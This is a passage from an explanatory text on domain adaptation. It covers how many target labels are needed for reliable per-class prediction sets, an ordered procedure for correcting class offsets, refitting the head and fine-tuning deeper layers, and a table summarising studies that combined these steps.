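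Suppose a camera takes pictures in a forest and on open ground, and the model recognizes foxes easily only in the forest. The foxes might all be in the forest, or some of the animals on open ground might be foxes too. The photographs are identical in both cases, so a method without target labels must produce the same lists of possible species, however many unlabelled photographs it has. If it adds "fox" to enough open-ground pictures to be reliable in the second case, its lists are needlessly long in the first.

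Han and colleagues tested models on NTU-60, a dataset of 60 human actions, using people who were not in the training data. In the six worst classes, the lists contained the right action 79% of the time with thresholds chosen from source labels, and 76% with thresholds chosen from 19 target labels per class. Thresholds chosen from target labels did better only once there were about 42 labels per class, or 2,520 in total.

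A method needs at least 74 labels per class to guarantee 90% coverage for all 60 classes at once, with 95% confidence and without automatically listing every class. By the same formula, two classes need 42 labels each. If one of them makes up 10% of the target data, finding 42 examples of it means labelling about 420 examples at random. Setting the thresholds accurately takes more labels, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many.

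These limits apply when the shift could be of any type. Under pure label shift, thresholds set on source data stay valid and need no target labels. The result is also about reliability in every class, which is harder to achieve than good average accuracy.

### A practical order of steps

Since no divergence can certify success in advance, the safest way to decide is to test each change on target labels that played no part in training. The evidence suggests this order:

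1. Score simple baselines on the held-out labels. These include always predicting the most common class, using the source model unchanged, and training a model only on target data.
2. Correct the offsets for the target's class proportions. If the sample is balanced by design, use the proportions expected in deployment instead.
3. Refit the head on frozen features.
4. Update deeper layers, starting from the refitted head and using small updates. Then check the offsets again, because training can change them.

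A step is worth keeping only if it improves the held-out score. For the offsets, that score should measure the quality of the probabilities, because a correct offset can leave accuracy unchanged, as it did at the clinics. If the target classes are new, the first step is to add a new head.

Small held-out sets can reveal only large differences between models. If two models disagree on 15% of cases, the difference in their accuracy measured on 50 held-out labels has a standard error of about 5 points, so only a gap of around 11 points or more is clearly distinguishable from noise. Detecting a 5-point gap 80% of the time takes about 460 labels. Cross-validation makes better use of a small sample, and in Ha and Chen's linear theory, choosing among several starting points for fine-tuning requires few additional labels.

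Researchers have tested some of these steps together:

| Combination | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the head, then update deeper layers | Kumar and colleagues, with large samples; Lee, Seo and colleagues, with three labels per class | Better on average than full fine-tuning alone |
| Update all layers, then correct the offsets | Mai and colleagues, mostly with large samples | Recovered much of the accuracy on missing classes, but choosing the offset was unreliable |
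| Diagnose the shift, then choose a remedy | Cai and colleagues, on three constructed shifts | Target accuracy rose each time |
| Diagnose which layers need to change, then tune mainly those | Syed and colleagues, on robots | Close to full fine-tuning with far fewer trainable weights |
| All four steps in order | None of these studies | Unknown |

The offsets come first, then the head, then the deeper layers, because each step has more weights to learn than the last. With two classes and ResNet-18, the steps learn one number, about 500 and about 11.2 million. This order doesn't always start with the part of the network that is wrong. When Lee and colleagues corrupted the images, tuning the first block worked best, so someone who knows that the target images come from a noisy camera has good reason to try the early layers sooner.
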